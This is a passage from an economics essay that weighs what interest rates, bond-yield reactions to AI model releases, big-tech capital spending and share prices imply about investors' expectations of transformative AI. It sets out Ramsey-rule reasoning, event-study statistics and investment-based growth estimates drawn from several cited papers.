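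Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and workers expect their consumption to fall by 3 percent a year. Under the Ramsey rule, they would lend even at a real rate of −5 percent. Owners of AI companies who expect their consumption to grow by 20 percent a year would borrow at rates up to 41 percent. If the owners could borrow freely from the workers, the rate would settle between the two. It can stay low only if lenders limit how much the owners borrow, or if the owners do not want more debt because their shares are so risky. In practice, wealthy people and large companies can borrow a lot, so the extreme version of the objection is doubtful.

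Chow and colleagues discuss a benchmark model by Iván Werning in which people cannot insure themselves against losing income. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − x

where x reflects the personal risk facing whoever most wants to save. This risk lowers the interest rate, but faster growth still raises it by as much as before. The result assumes that personal risk does not change with total output, which is exactly what would happen if AI replaced workers. With γ at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 11 percent adds 9 points to the rate, so x would have to rise by at least 9 points to keep the rate from going up. For growth of 30 percent, it would have to rise by 28.

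Workers' expectations also depend on politics. On Macro Musings, Halperin suggested that an economy growing that fast would have enough to give everyone a share, perhaps through a universal basic income, though he had no clear picture of the policy. Workers who counted on such payments would have less reason to save. This objection therefore holds only if savers expect AI to be transformative and governments to share little of the gain.

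Saving by the rich could also keep rates low. In a 2026 paper by Ricardo Caballero, as summarised by Andrews and Farboodi, AI's gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income and therefore demand more safe assets. Ordinary consumption smoothing would not explain this saving, because people who expect to become far richer should spend more now. The wealthy would have to save out of habit, for their heirs or because they value wealth itself.

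Firms might also absorb the extra savings. In *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?*, Cowen expects the demand for capital spending to be extremely high in a true AI boom. He had been less sure in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), where he argued that the owners of capital capture little of the gain from fundamental inventions. If that is right, firms may not earn enough from AI to bid up rates. But the gains would then reach ordinary savers through better and cheaper goods, and those savers would have more reason to spend now. Cowen's 2023 argument therefore conflicts with Caballero's explanation, which depends on the gains staying with the wealthy.

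### A race to own AI labour

Unequal gains can also push rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, while productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and a household's share depends on how much capital it owns that day:

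household's share of AI labour ∝ (its capital ÷ average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share of AI labour and has no reason to compete for it. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour, so each household accumulates capital to try to get a larger share. But all households in the model are identical and do the same, so they give up consumption and their shares stay equal.

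Bonds do not count towards a household's share. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital loses ground in the race, and wants compensation:

bond rate ≈ return on capital + premium for the lost claim on AI labour

The premium grows with λ, with the chance that AI arrives before the loan ends, and with the value of future AI labour relative to the capital stock. The table shows first-year rates under two forecasts of when AI will arrive, one from Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

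| Forecast and competition | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, none (λ = 0) | 3.1 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Cotra, proportional (λ = 1) | 9.9 percent | 12.2 percent |
| Cotra, strong (λ = 4) | 10.9 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Metaculus, none (λ = 0) | 3.1 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Metaculus, proportional (λ = 1) | 16.3 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Metaculus, strong (λ = 4) | 18.5 percent | 15.4 percent |

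The race affects short-term interest rates most. Without it, the one-year rate would hardly react, because transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. But the race makes even a small chance worth preparing for, since the allocation of AI labour is permanent. If the model were right, low rates would be stronger evidence against transformative AI than Chow and his co-authors claim.

However, the model's other predictions are hard to believe. Households initially save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca calls extreme. The model also assumes a fixed supply of AI labour, although real companies could build more data centres. Maresca leaves a version in which households can invest in additional AI for future research.

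The race raises rates only because the model treats bonds and capital differently. A household that owned bonds could sell them as AI approached and buy shares in AI companies. If bonds counted as much as capital, the premium would disappear and the bond rate would follow the return on capital. That return falls in the model as households accumulate more capital, so the race would lower rates.

According to Blockworks, Maresca says his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital and tries to buy more of it, while in the 2026 model many people can save only in safe assets. If real savers include both kinds, the two effects on interest rates could partly cancel, and theory alone cannot determine whether rates would rise or fall.

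### Safer government debt

Investors infer real rates from government bonds, whose yields also reflect the risk of holding them. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that AI could reduce this risk. According to PIMCO's summary of their argument, American tax revenue rises strongly with long-run productivity, while government spending responds much less. Faster growth would therefore improve the budget and make Treasury bonds safer, so the bonds' value depends partly on AI. Treasury yields could fall even if everyone expected to be richer.

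PIMCO notes that the argument leaves out possible increases in transfer payments. AI that replaced workers could force the government to support many more people, and would also reduce the wages on which much federal revenue depends. Inflation-linked bonds should benefit less than ordinary ones, because they already protect investors if the government lets inflation erode its debts.

There is also a limit to how far safer debt can lower yields. It might plausibly offset the 1 percentage point or so that a 10 percent chance of abundance can add to a ten-year yield. But it could offset the effect of a 50 percent chance only if investors had previously demanded about 7 points for the risk of holding American debt. According to Halperin, the thirty-year real yield was only 2.75 percent in March 2026, its highest level in 20 to 25 years.

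### Bets that pay when money no longer matters

Even investors who are sure that transformative AI is coming may have no good way to profit from bonds. An asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would sell for little the day before, because by the time it pays, everyone will be dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. A buyer a week earlier would know this and wouldn't pay much either, and the same reasoning extends back to the present. Investors who foresee a payment ordinarily buy the asset early and drive up its price, but this payment would be worth little to any of them.

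Critics of the interest-rate argument conclude that rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers rather than those of the best-informed investors. The world saves roughly a quarter of its output, or about $30 trillion a year. If a billionaire who expects the end of scarcity spends an extra billion dollars, world saving falls by about 0.003 percent. An investor who bets on higher interest rates therefore needs other people to change their minds while money still matters.

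In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) answer the claim that informed people have nothing to gain by acting on their beliefs. They argue that someone who expects transformative AI can borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now. This does not show, however, that such people could move the market.

If private borrowing affects rates as much as government deficits do in Laubach's estimate, raising long-term real rates by 1 percentage point would take extra borrowing of about 4 percent of GDP, or $1.2 trillion a year in the United States. A million people who expect transformative AI would each have to borrow and spend $1.2 million a year. Few could borrow that much or would want to spend it so quickly.

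Professional investors could still move yields by selling bonds if they expect other people's views to change. Chow and colleagues cite a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron in which consumers are entirely short-sighted but investors look ahead, and argue that in such a case markets can price in AI even if most households ignore it. People disagree about whether enough investors would hold such positions for years. Investors who expect money to keep some value after AI arrives may also prefer other bets, such as shares in AI companies.

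If the critics are right, low rates still show that most savers do not expect transformative AI. But the rates provide little evidence about what the best-informed investors know, which was the reason for looking at market rates.

### How much of the signal remains

The objections differ in how strong a belief they can hide, and in whether the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

| Reason for low rates | Effect on the growth signal | Would extinction risk still raise rates? |
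|---|---|---|
| New or better goods | Removed if they fully offset growth in consumption, otherwise weaker | Yes |
| Relative consumption | Removed only if nothing else matters to people | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Weaker, or removed if ruin is likely enough | Yes, unless fear of disasters with survivors outweighs it |
| Gains that go to a few | Can be removed or reversed | Yes, for savers who share the risk |
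| Safer government debt | Weaker | Yes |
| Too few informed investors | Informed beliefs can be hidden completely | Only if many savers fear it |

The risk of extinction would raise rates only slightly in most of these cases. Chow and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk that transformative AI causes extinction. With that assumption, an investor who sees a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years faces a 1.5 percent chance of extinction, which adds 0.15 percentage points to a ten-year yield. Even if the chance of transformative AI is 50 percent, extinction risk adds only 0.8 points. If something hides the effect of expected growth on rates, a belief in transformative AI would be visible in rates only if investors thought AI much more dangerous than Chow and colleagues assume.

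The possibility of a hidden signal puts a limit on how strong the evidence from rates can be. Let q be the probability that one of these mechanisms keeps yields ordinary whatever investors believe, and let R be the likelihood ratio that low rates would provide if none of them did. Then

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [q + (1 − q)/R]

The table's starting values, shown under q = 0, are the earlier ratios for a ten-year bond and a boom that could begin at any time during the decade.

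| Chance investors see by 2036 | q = 0 | q = 10 percent | q = 30 percent | q = 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 percent | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 percent | 9 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 percent | about 1,100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/q, however confident investors would be. Low rates can therefore lower a probability from 20 percent to 10 percent only if q is below 44 percent. Lowering it from 30 percent to 10 percent requires q to be below 26 percent.

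A q of about 30 percent seems reasonable, though this is a judgement. Unequal gains are a serious possibility, and nobody has measured how strongly they would affect safe rates, but the other mechanisms mostly need extreme assumptions to keep rates low when investors strongly expect transformative AI. Suppose q is 30 percent, and investors would assign transformative AI by 2036 a 50 percent probability if it were coming and zero if it were not. An ordinary yield would then lower a forecaster's probability from 20 to 7 percent. If investors would assign it only a 20 percent probability when it was coming, the same yield would lower the forecaster's probability from 20 to 13 percent.

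## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Nobody knows what real interest rates would be if investors ignored AI, so the level of rates is weak evidence about what investors believe. Changes over a few days or weeks avoid much of this problem, because slow influences on rates, such as ageing populations and long-run saving habits, hardly change in that time. Researchers can therefore compare yields just before and after investors learn something about AI without knowing the baseline. Economists have long used this method, called an event study, to measure how markets react to central bank decisions, and since 2025 several have applied it to the release of AI models.

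### What a change in yields can reveal

An event study measures how much investors revise their beliefs. Suppose they see some chance that transformative AI will make money worthless before a bond matures in T years, and that news changes this chance from p₀ to p₁. The formula for the largest effect on a yield then gives

change in yield = ln[(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ T

If a ten-year yield falls by 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points, investors may have lowered their probability of transformative AI from 5 to 4 percent, from 20 to 19.2 percent, or from 50 to 49.5 percent. We can't tell which from the change alone, only that investors who lowered their probability by 1 point must have started with at least 1 percent.

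Yields also respond only to surprises. If a new model is as good as investors expected, yields should not move, even if they are convinced that transformative AI is near. Over many releases, the surprises should roughly cancel out, because investors who keep being surprised in the same direction have a reason to change their forecasts.

### Lower yields around 30 releases

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 15 model release dates in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. It compared bond yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after. The window starts early because some outsiders try a model before the public can. Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average, and yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds also fell. The declines were not statistically significant in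 a window of five days on either side.

Bond yields moved by ordinary amounts around AI model releases, but they tended to fall. This was unexpected because, if releases carry important news about AI, yields should move more than usual around them, sometimes up and sometimes down.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi now leave DeepSeek out of the main sample and keep the four developers whose models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. They extend the main window to 30 trading days on either side of a release and also report results for 15 days on either side. Average yields again fall by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they stay lower for about six weeks after a release.

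Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and a simple average would count the same market move several times. The new version therefore uses a regression that splits each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day, then adds up the daily effects over the window. This works only if every release has the same effect and the effects of neighbouring releases add together.

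Yields move for many reasons, so a decline means little until one knows how often a decline of that size occurs by chance. Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests:

- The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number of dates in each calendar year. They repeat this 5,000 times and count how often random dates produce a change as extreme as the real one. The test is valid if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random.
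- The time-shift test keeps the release dates in their actual order and spacing, and moves the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for the possibility that one laboratory's release prompts another's, but it needs yield data from long after each release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore had to drop the eight dates after early July 2025.

The table below gives the resulting p-values. Each is the probability of a change in yields at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. The p-values are corrected for the many maturities Andrews and Farboodi tested. The last two rows sort the releases by how AI forecasts changed around them.

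| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast date for general AI | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later forecast date for general AI | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is moderate in the shorter window and weak in the longer one.

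### Good and bad news about AI progress

Andrews and Farboodi sort the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, whose users predict when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. Andrews and Farboodi count a release as good news about AI progress if the median forecast date moved earlier within 15 trading days of the release, and as bad news if it moved later.

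Yields fell around the releases that brought good news and hardly changed around the others. They also tended to fall more when a forecast moved further towards an earlier date. For the ten-year inflation-linked bond, the rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. In the longer window, the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

Chow and his co-authors would predict the opposite. Also, if good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been bad in every respect. On another Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases, but also by 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The forecast was already above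 95 percent by autumn 2023, so nearly all of the difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023.

Another weakness of sorting by forecasts is that a revision measured over six weeks reflects everything forecasters learned during that time, including news unrelated to the release.

### What the standard model implies

Andrews and Farboodi use their model with one representative household to infer beliefs from the decline. They use the real interest rates that bond prices imply for the period from 10 to 20 years after each release. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with ordinary dates.

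The decline was about the same for every year in this period. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered the more distant rates by more, so uncertainty explains little of the decline in the model. The remaining explanations are lower expected growth, a lower probability of extreme outcomes (extinction or an economy without scarcity), or a mixture of the two. If the whole decline comes from lower expected growth, and γ is 2, expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.098 ÷ 2, or 0.049 percentage points. If it comes entirely from extreme outcomes, their yearly probability fell by 0.098 percentage points.

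Multiplied by 30 releases, these numbers mean that expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, enough to turn growth of 2 percent into near stagnation. It is hard to believe that AI releases made investors that pessimistic. The yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least that high at the start, unless it rose between releases. A yearly chance of 2.93 percent adds up to about 26 percent over a decade. It would also have added nearly 3 points to real rates, so rates without AI must have been clearly negative in late 2022.

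Even if these numbers were right, they would provide little evidence about the years before 2036. The period from 10 to 20 years ahead starts in late 2032 for the first release in the sample and in December 2035 for the last, so the calculation mostly measures beliefs about the late 2030s and early 2040s.

Comparing ordinary with inflation-linked bonds indicates that changes in the chance of extinction or the end of scarcity cannot explain all of the movement in yields. If that chance falls from 5 to 4 percent, the prices of both kinds of bond rise by about 1 percent, so their ratio stays the same. But around the releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity. The change is marginally significant for nine-year bonds and clearer for longer ones. Part of the decline in ordinary yields may therefore come from lower expected inflation.

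In their 2025 abstract, Andrews and Farboodi used the model to interpret the yield movements and wrote that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. In the 2026 version, they present this as one interpretation among several. The model implies surprisingly large changes in belief and assumes that people can insure themselves against every risk. Yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about growth if AI's gains go to a few people, the rich save most of the gains, or faster growth makes government debt safer.

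The data allow a partial test of only one explanation, that investors came to see the American government as a safer borrower. If they had, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen. It hardly changed around the releases that brought good news, apart from some movement early in the window. Corporate yields fell along with Treasury yields, and the gap between them did not widen, as it probably would have if only government debt had become safer. This counts somewhat against the explanation, though AI news could also have made some corporate borrowers safer.

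### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer. Companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025.

Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points relative to trend around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 around open ones. The gap between open and closed releases is statistically clearer than either response alone. When Björkegren pools all releases, the effect is close to zero.

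The size of the yield changes is much less puzzling when open and closed releases are considered together. If open releases raise yields about as much as closed ones lower them, investors need not have made the huge total revision that the closed releases alone imply. But the opposite directions are puzzling, because open and closed models use similar technology. If yields fell because investors changed their minds about what the technology can do for growth, both kinds of release should push yields in the same direction.

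One possible explanation is that open models lead many more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would raise interest rates. Investors might also expect the gains from open models to go to different people. Or the release dates of the two groups may coincide with unrelated market moves. Björkegren considers all three explanations possible and stresses that there is little data.

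He also fails to reproduce the split between good and bad news. Yields in his sample show no clear difference between releases where Metaculus forecasts moved closer and those where they moved further away. Model performance and the developer's country do not explain the pattern either. The two studies may be compatible, because the main sample of Andrews and Farboodi contains only closed models. Among Björkegren's closed releases, yields do seem to fall more when forecasts move closer, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still decline after good news, but the result is less statistically significant.

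### Three-day windows

Christensen and Rudebusch use much shorter windows, from the day before a release to the day after it. They adopt 26 of the release dates in the Andrews and Farboodi sample, ending in September 2025. They correct the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, when Google made it available.

Christensen and Rudebusch ask whether AI news can explain why the natural rate, r*, has risen since 2020. Each of their four estimates of r* fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points inside the AI windows. Over all days, the same estimates rose by roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points from their lows. So the market's immediate reaction to AI model releases did not cause the rise. They note that investors may learn about AI gradually, for example from company earnings calls or seeing the technology spread.

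Real yields for five to ten years ahead fell more than r* did. The average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report imply a total fall of about 63 basis points across the AI windows, of which the fall in r* makes up between a third and somewhat more than half. The rest would come from lower premiums for holding long or illiquid bonds, which can fall without any change in beliefs about growth.

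The authors criticise Andrews and Farboodi for using long windows. Investors have a strong incentive to interpret news quickly, and each additional day brings more news about inflation, budgets and the Federal Reserve. In the three-day windows, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by just under 4 basis points per release, less than half of the decline in the longer windows. Yields fell in both cases, which makes it less likely that the long windows alone produced the result. But a short window can miss news that leaked earlier.

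### Few events, early moves and other news

An average over only 30 dates is still noisy. Statistics from Christensen and Rudebusch imply that the ten-year yield typically moves by about 6 basis points a day. If daily moves are independent, the typical move over 30 trading days is about 35 basis points. Averaging 15 separate windows of this length still leaves noise of about 9 basis points, not much smaller than the 12-point decline in the 2025 study.

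Doubling the number of releases adds few independent tests, because the windows around the later releases cover much of the same market history. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period from November 2022 to December 2025 has only about 800 trading days. An average day therefore falls in more than two windows, and an average day in 2025 falls in about four.

The timing of the decline is another reason for caution. In the 2026 study, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks can explain some of this. The research organisation METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Björkegren adds that rumours about GPT-5's quality had circulated for months. But the bond market is enormous, and the few people who test a model early are mostly not bond traders. It is not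 obvious how their impressions would move Treasury yields two or three weeks before a release, when Nvidia's share price showed no lasting response to the same releases.

Other news may have coincided with the releases by chance. GPT-4 and the first Claude model appeared on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could have moved yields by itself. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis without each possible set of one, two or three dates. Yields fell around good-news releases in every case, although the result was not statistically significant for some sets. The result also held at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. They then drew the random comparison dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation figures, jobs reports, retail sales reports, Treasury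 auctions or big technology conferences. For long bonds, the decline around good-news releases was still unusually large compared with those dates.

These checks make it unlikely that one unusual event explains the result, but they do not rule out a run of coincidences. Christensen and Rudebusch also add up the changes in r* around Federal Reserve meetings and find a fall of 6 to 39 basis points, about as large as the fall around AI releases. Both declines came in a period when r* rose overall. Nobody has a good explanation for the decline around Federal Reserve meetings in these years, so the decline around AI releases may not need an explanation specific to AI.

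The consistent direction is also suspicious, because investors who noticed it could have bought long bonds before each expected release and sold them afterwards. A bond that makes one payment in 20 years gains about 2 percent when its yield falls by 10 basis points. The profit was not guaranteed, since release dates are uncertain, but a predictable gain of this size should attract traders and then disappear. Many investors now know about the pattern, so releases from 2026 will be a useful test.

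### Disbelief or serious attention

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these declines in yields. A sceptic of transformative AI who accepts the standard theory can argue that yields fell because each new model led investors to expect AI to add a little less to growth than they had thought, or to consider extreme outcomes a little less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases seem to move the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI. The sceptic's reading, that investors lowered their probability of extreme outcomes, also implies that they had taken those outcomes seriously before, since a probability can fall only if it was above zero.

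However, neither conclusion follows from a decline of 10 basis points. Yields could move the same way if investors expected AI to lower inflation slightly, or to let the Federal Reserve cut rates a little sooner, without considering explosive growth at all. Andrews and Farboodi's definition of transformative AI also requires much less than growth of 30 percent a year. The results are compatible with investors putting the chance of such growth by 2036 at either zero or 20 percent.

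The event studies should therefore get a likelihood ratio close to 1 as direct evidence about transformative AI by 2036. They are more useful for deciding how much weight to put on the level of interest rates. If yields do fall when investors learn that AI is progressing faster, the standard theory is incomplete, and low rates are easier to reconcile with strong expectations of AI. Suppose the observed declines are 1.6 times as likely if some mechanism keeps investors' beliefs from showing up in interest rates. A 30 percent probability that such a mechanism exists then rises to about 41 percent. The factor of 1.6 is a judgement, and Björkegren's results for open models are a reason not to make it larger.

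With this change, low rates are somewhat weaker evidence against transformative AI. If investors would assign a 50 percent chance to transformative AI by 2036 when it was coming and no chance otherwise, an ordinary yield would lower a forecaster's probability from 20 percent to about 9 percent, compared with 7 percent without the change. If they would assign only a 20 percent chance when it was coming, the forecaster's probability would fall to 14 percent, compared with 13 percent.

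## What AI investment and share prices imply

Growth, productivity and bond yields show few signs of a coming transformation, but corporate investment in AI has risen sharply. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, and some economists treat this spending as a forecast of faster growth by firms that will lose heavily if they are wrong.

### Capital spending in 2026

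Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table combines these figures with those in Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
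| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

The plans total $720 to $740 billion, somewhat more than 2 percent of American GDP. That overstates AI investment in the United States, because the figures are worldwide and about a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter was outside its cloud business. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect another large increase in 2027, without giving a number. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) cites a projection of $935 billion for the four largest cloud companies.

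The companies can no longer pay for all of this spending from their current business. Including Oracle, they spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

### From spending to expected growth

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how productive AI must become for this investment to break even. They assume that firms maximise their value, so a firm keeps buying equipment until the last dollar just earns its cost. In their model, if AI becomes twice as productive, the most profitable stock of AI equipment also doubles. The growth in AI equipment therefore reveals how large a productivity gain firms expect.

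The five firms in the paper, the four above and Oracle, invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the 2022 spending only replaced it, which implies a stock of 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. For 2024 to 2027 they add up actual spending, company plans and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, and get $2,452 billion. This money has to enlarge the stock and also replace what wears out along the way:

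new stock ÷ old stock = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7

So the firms must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7. The new stock is worth about $1.7 trillion. Each dollar of it has to earn 40 cents a year (25 cents to replace worn-out equipment and 15 cents as a return for investors), or about $670 billion in total. In the model, capital receives a third of the sector's output, so the sector has to produce about $2 trillion a year, though the paper gives $2.3 trillion in one place.

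AI made up about 3.1 percent of output before the boom. Multiplying that share by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, or less than 1 percentage point a year. That gain is three to six times Acemoglu's estimates and comes over a shorter period, but it is far below explosive growth. The result doesn't depend heavily on the guess for 2027. If spending that year equalled the 2026 forecast, the factor would be 2.4 and the gain in GDP about 4 percent.

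Wachter and Wachter get their larger growth figures by adding further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | Total gain in GDP from AI | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| One ("transformative") | 50 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| Two ("singularity") | 25 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent |

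Wachter and Wachter set these probabilities at 50 percent because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, rather than deriving them from the investment data. In their model, nobody investing from 2024 to 2027 anticipates the later booms, so a 10 percent chance in each year would fit the spending to date equally well. It would also lower the average gain across the three scenarios from 26 percent to 8.5 percent.

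Even the "singularity" scenario falls short of the definition of explosive growth. If GDP went from 5 to 58 percent above its old path in two years, AI would be adding about 23 percent a year, and according to the paper, capital would probably take longer than two years to adjust.

### Whether the firms expect growth

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be wrong, as they were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Many professional investors now suspect a similar mistake. PYMNTS reports that in a November 2026 Bank of America survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to invest more. Customers are more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in the summer of 2026, and none planned to cut their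 AI budget.

Firms can also invest heavily without expecting the whole market to grow. Suppose two companies each sell $100 billion of computing a year, and both believe only one will survive and take over the other's customers. If each builds enough capacity to serve everyone, total capacity doubles even though neither expects total sales to rise. The gamble can be rational if the winner's profits are high enough. One investment officer quoted in CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) thinks companies "are trying to one-up each other" on spending.

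To answer this objection, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But this calculation does not distinguish a firm that expects AI to create new demand from one that expects to take its rivals' customers, because both would increase their own stock of equipment by the same factor.

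Defending an existing business is another motive for investing in AI. Alphabet's search revenue grew by 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the first, and some investors fear that AI is displacing search. If Alphabet would lose $50 billion of yearly profit by falling behind in AI, it can gain from spending almost that much a year just to keep that profit. It would be maximising its value, as the paper assumes, but its spending would not imply economic growth.

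Firms may also invest too little, because their managers are cautious or because they have market power and hold back capacity to keep prices high. Supply also limits spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

The short life of the equipment matters more than any of this for a forecast about 2036. At the paper's depreciation rate, a chip keeps only about 8 percent of its 2026 value by 2035. A company certain of transformative AI in 2035 would have little reason to buy chips for it now, though it might start on power supplies and buildings. Most of the current spending therefore has to pay off by the early 2030s, and it is mainly evidence of what firms expect to sell by then.

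### Growth and share prices

Shares, unlike chips, don't wear out, so their prices should reflect profits in the 2030s and beyond. But faster growth affects share prices in two opposite ways. It raises future profits, and it also makes investors want a higher return for waiting, as the Ramsey rule implies. If dividends D grow at a constant rate g forever, then

price = D ÷ (required return − g)

Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption, and the required return is ρ + γg plus a premium for the risk of shares. Then

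price ÷ D = 1 ÷ [ρ + risk premium + (γ − 1) × g]

When γ is 1, growth drops out of the formula. The table uses a ρ of 1 percent and a risk premium of 2 percentage points.

| γ | Price ÷ dividend, 2 percent growth | 5 percent growth | 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | no finite price |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 3 |

Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1, so they also disagree about whether news of explosive growth should raise or lower share prices. Extinction risk lowers prices whatever the value of γ. With γ at 1, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent cuts the ratio from 33 to 25.

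Wachter and Wachter nevertheless use share prices to estimate how often AI booms will occur after 2030. In May 2026, the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 percent of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent a year, they must expect dividends to grow about 7 percent a year. Dividing that 7 percent by the 170 percent gain from one boom gives about a 4 percent chance of a boom each year.

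That estimate is fragile. It requires AI booms to account for all dividend growth, and it leaves out the money companies return to shareholders through buybacks. If shares carry a risk premium of 3 points instead of 5, buybacks pay out another 1.5 percent a year, and dividends would grow by 2 percent without AI, the yearly chance falls to about 0.7 percent. The estimate also holds the required return fixed. Later in the paper, Wachter and Wachter let returns adjust to growth. The price of a claim on everything people consume then stays at 49.5 times consumption whatever happens to AI, so no one could use that ratio to learn about future booms.

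Listed companies may also miss much of the gain from transformative AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, OpenAI still raises money privately, and the firms that profit most may not exist yet. Competition could also pass the gains on to consumers. Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* describes the risk that customers of the leading laboratories will switch to cheaper models.

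The falls of late 2026 illustrate how many things besides AI's capabilities move share prices. On 25 November an index of chip makers was 43 percent below its June record, according to CNA. Nvidia's price fell from 25 to 9.8 times its expected yearly earnings during the year, Mint reports, even though analysts kept raising their forecasts for the sector. The brokerage JM Financial, cited by NDTV Profit, blames the cost of borrowing, the quality of the financing and political resistance to data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connects a 4.4 percent fall in the S&P 500 to midterm voters who backed limits on data centres. Such limits could delay AI, but none of these causes is new evidence about what the technology can do. The S&P 500 was still up 8.1 percent for the year on 2 December, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared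 Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

### AI shares as insurance

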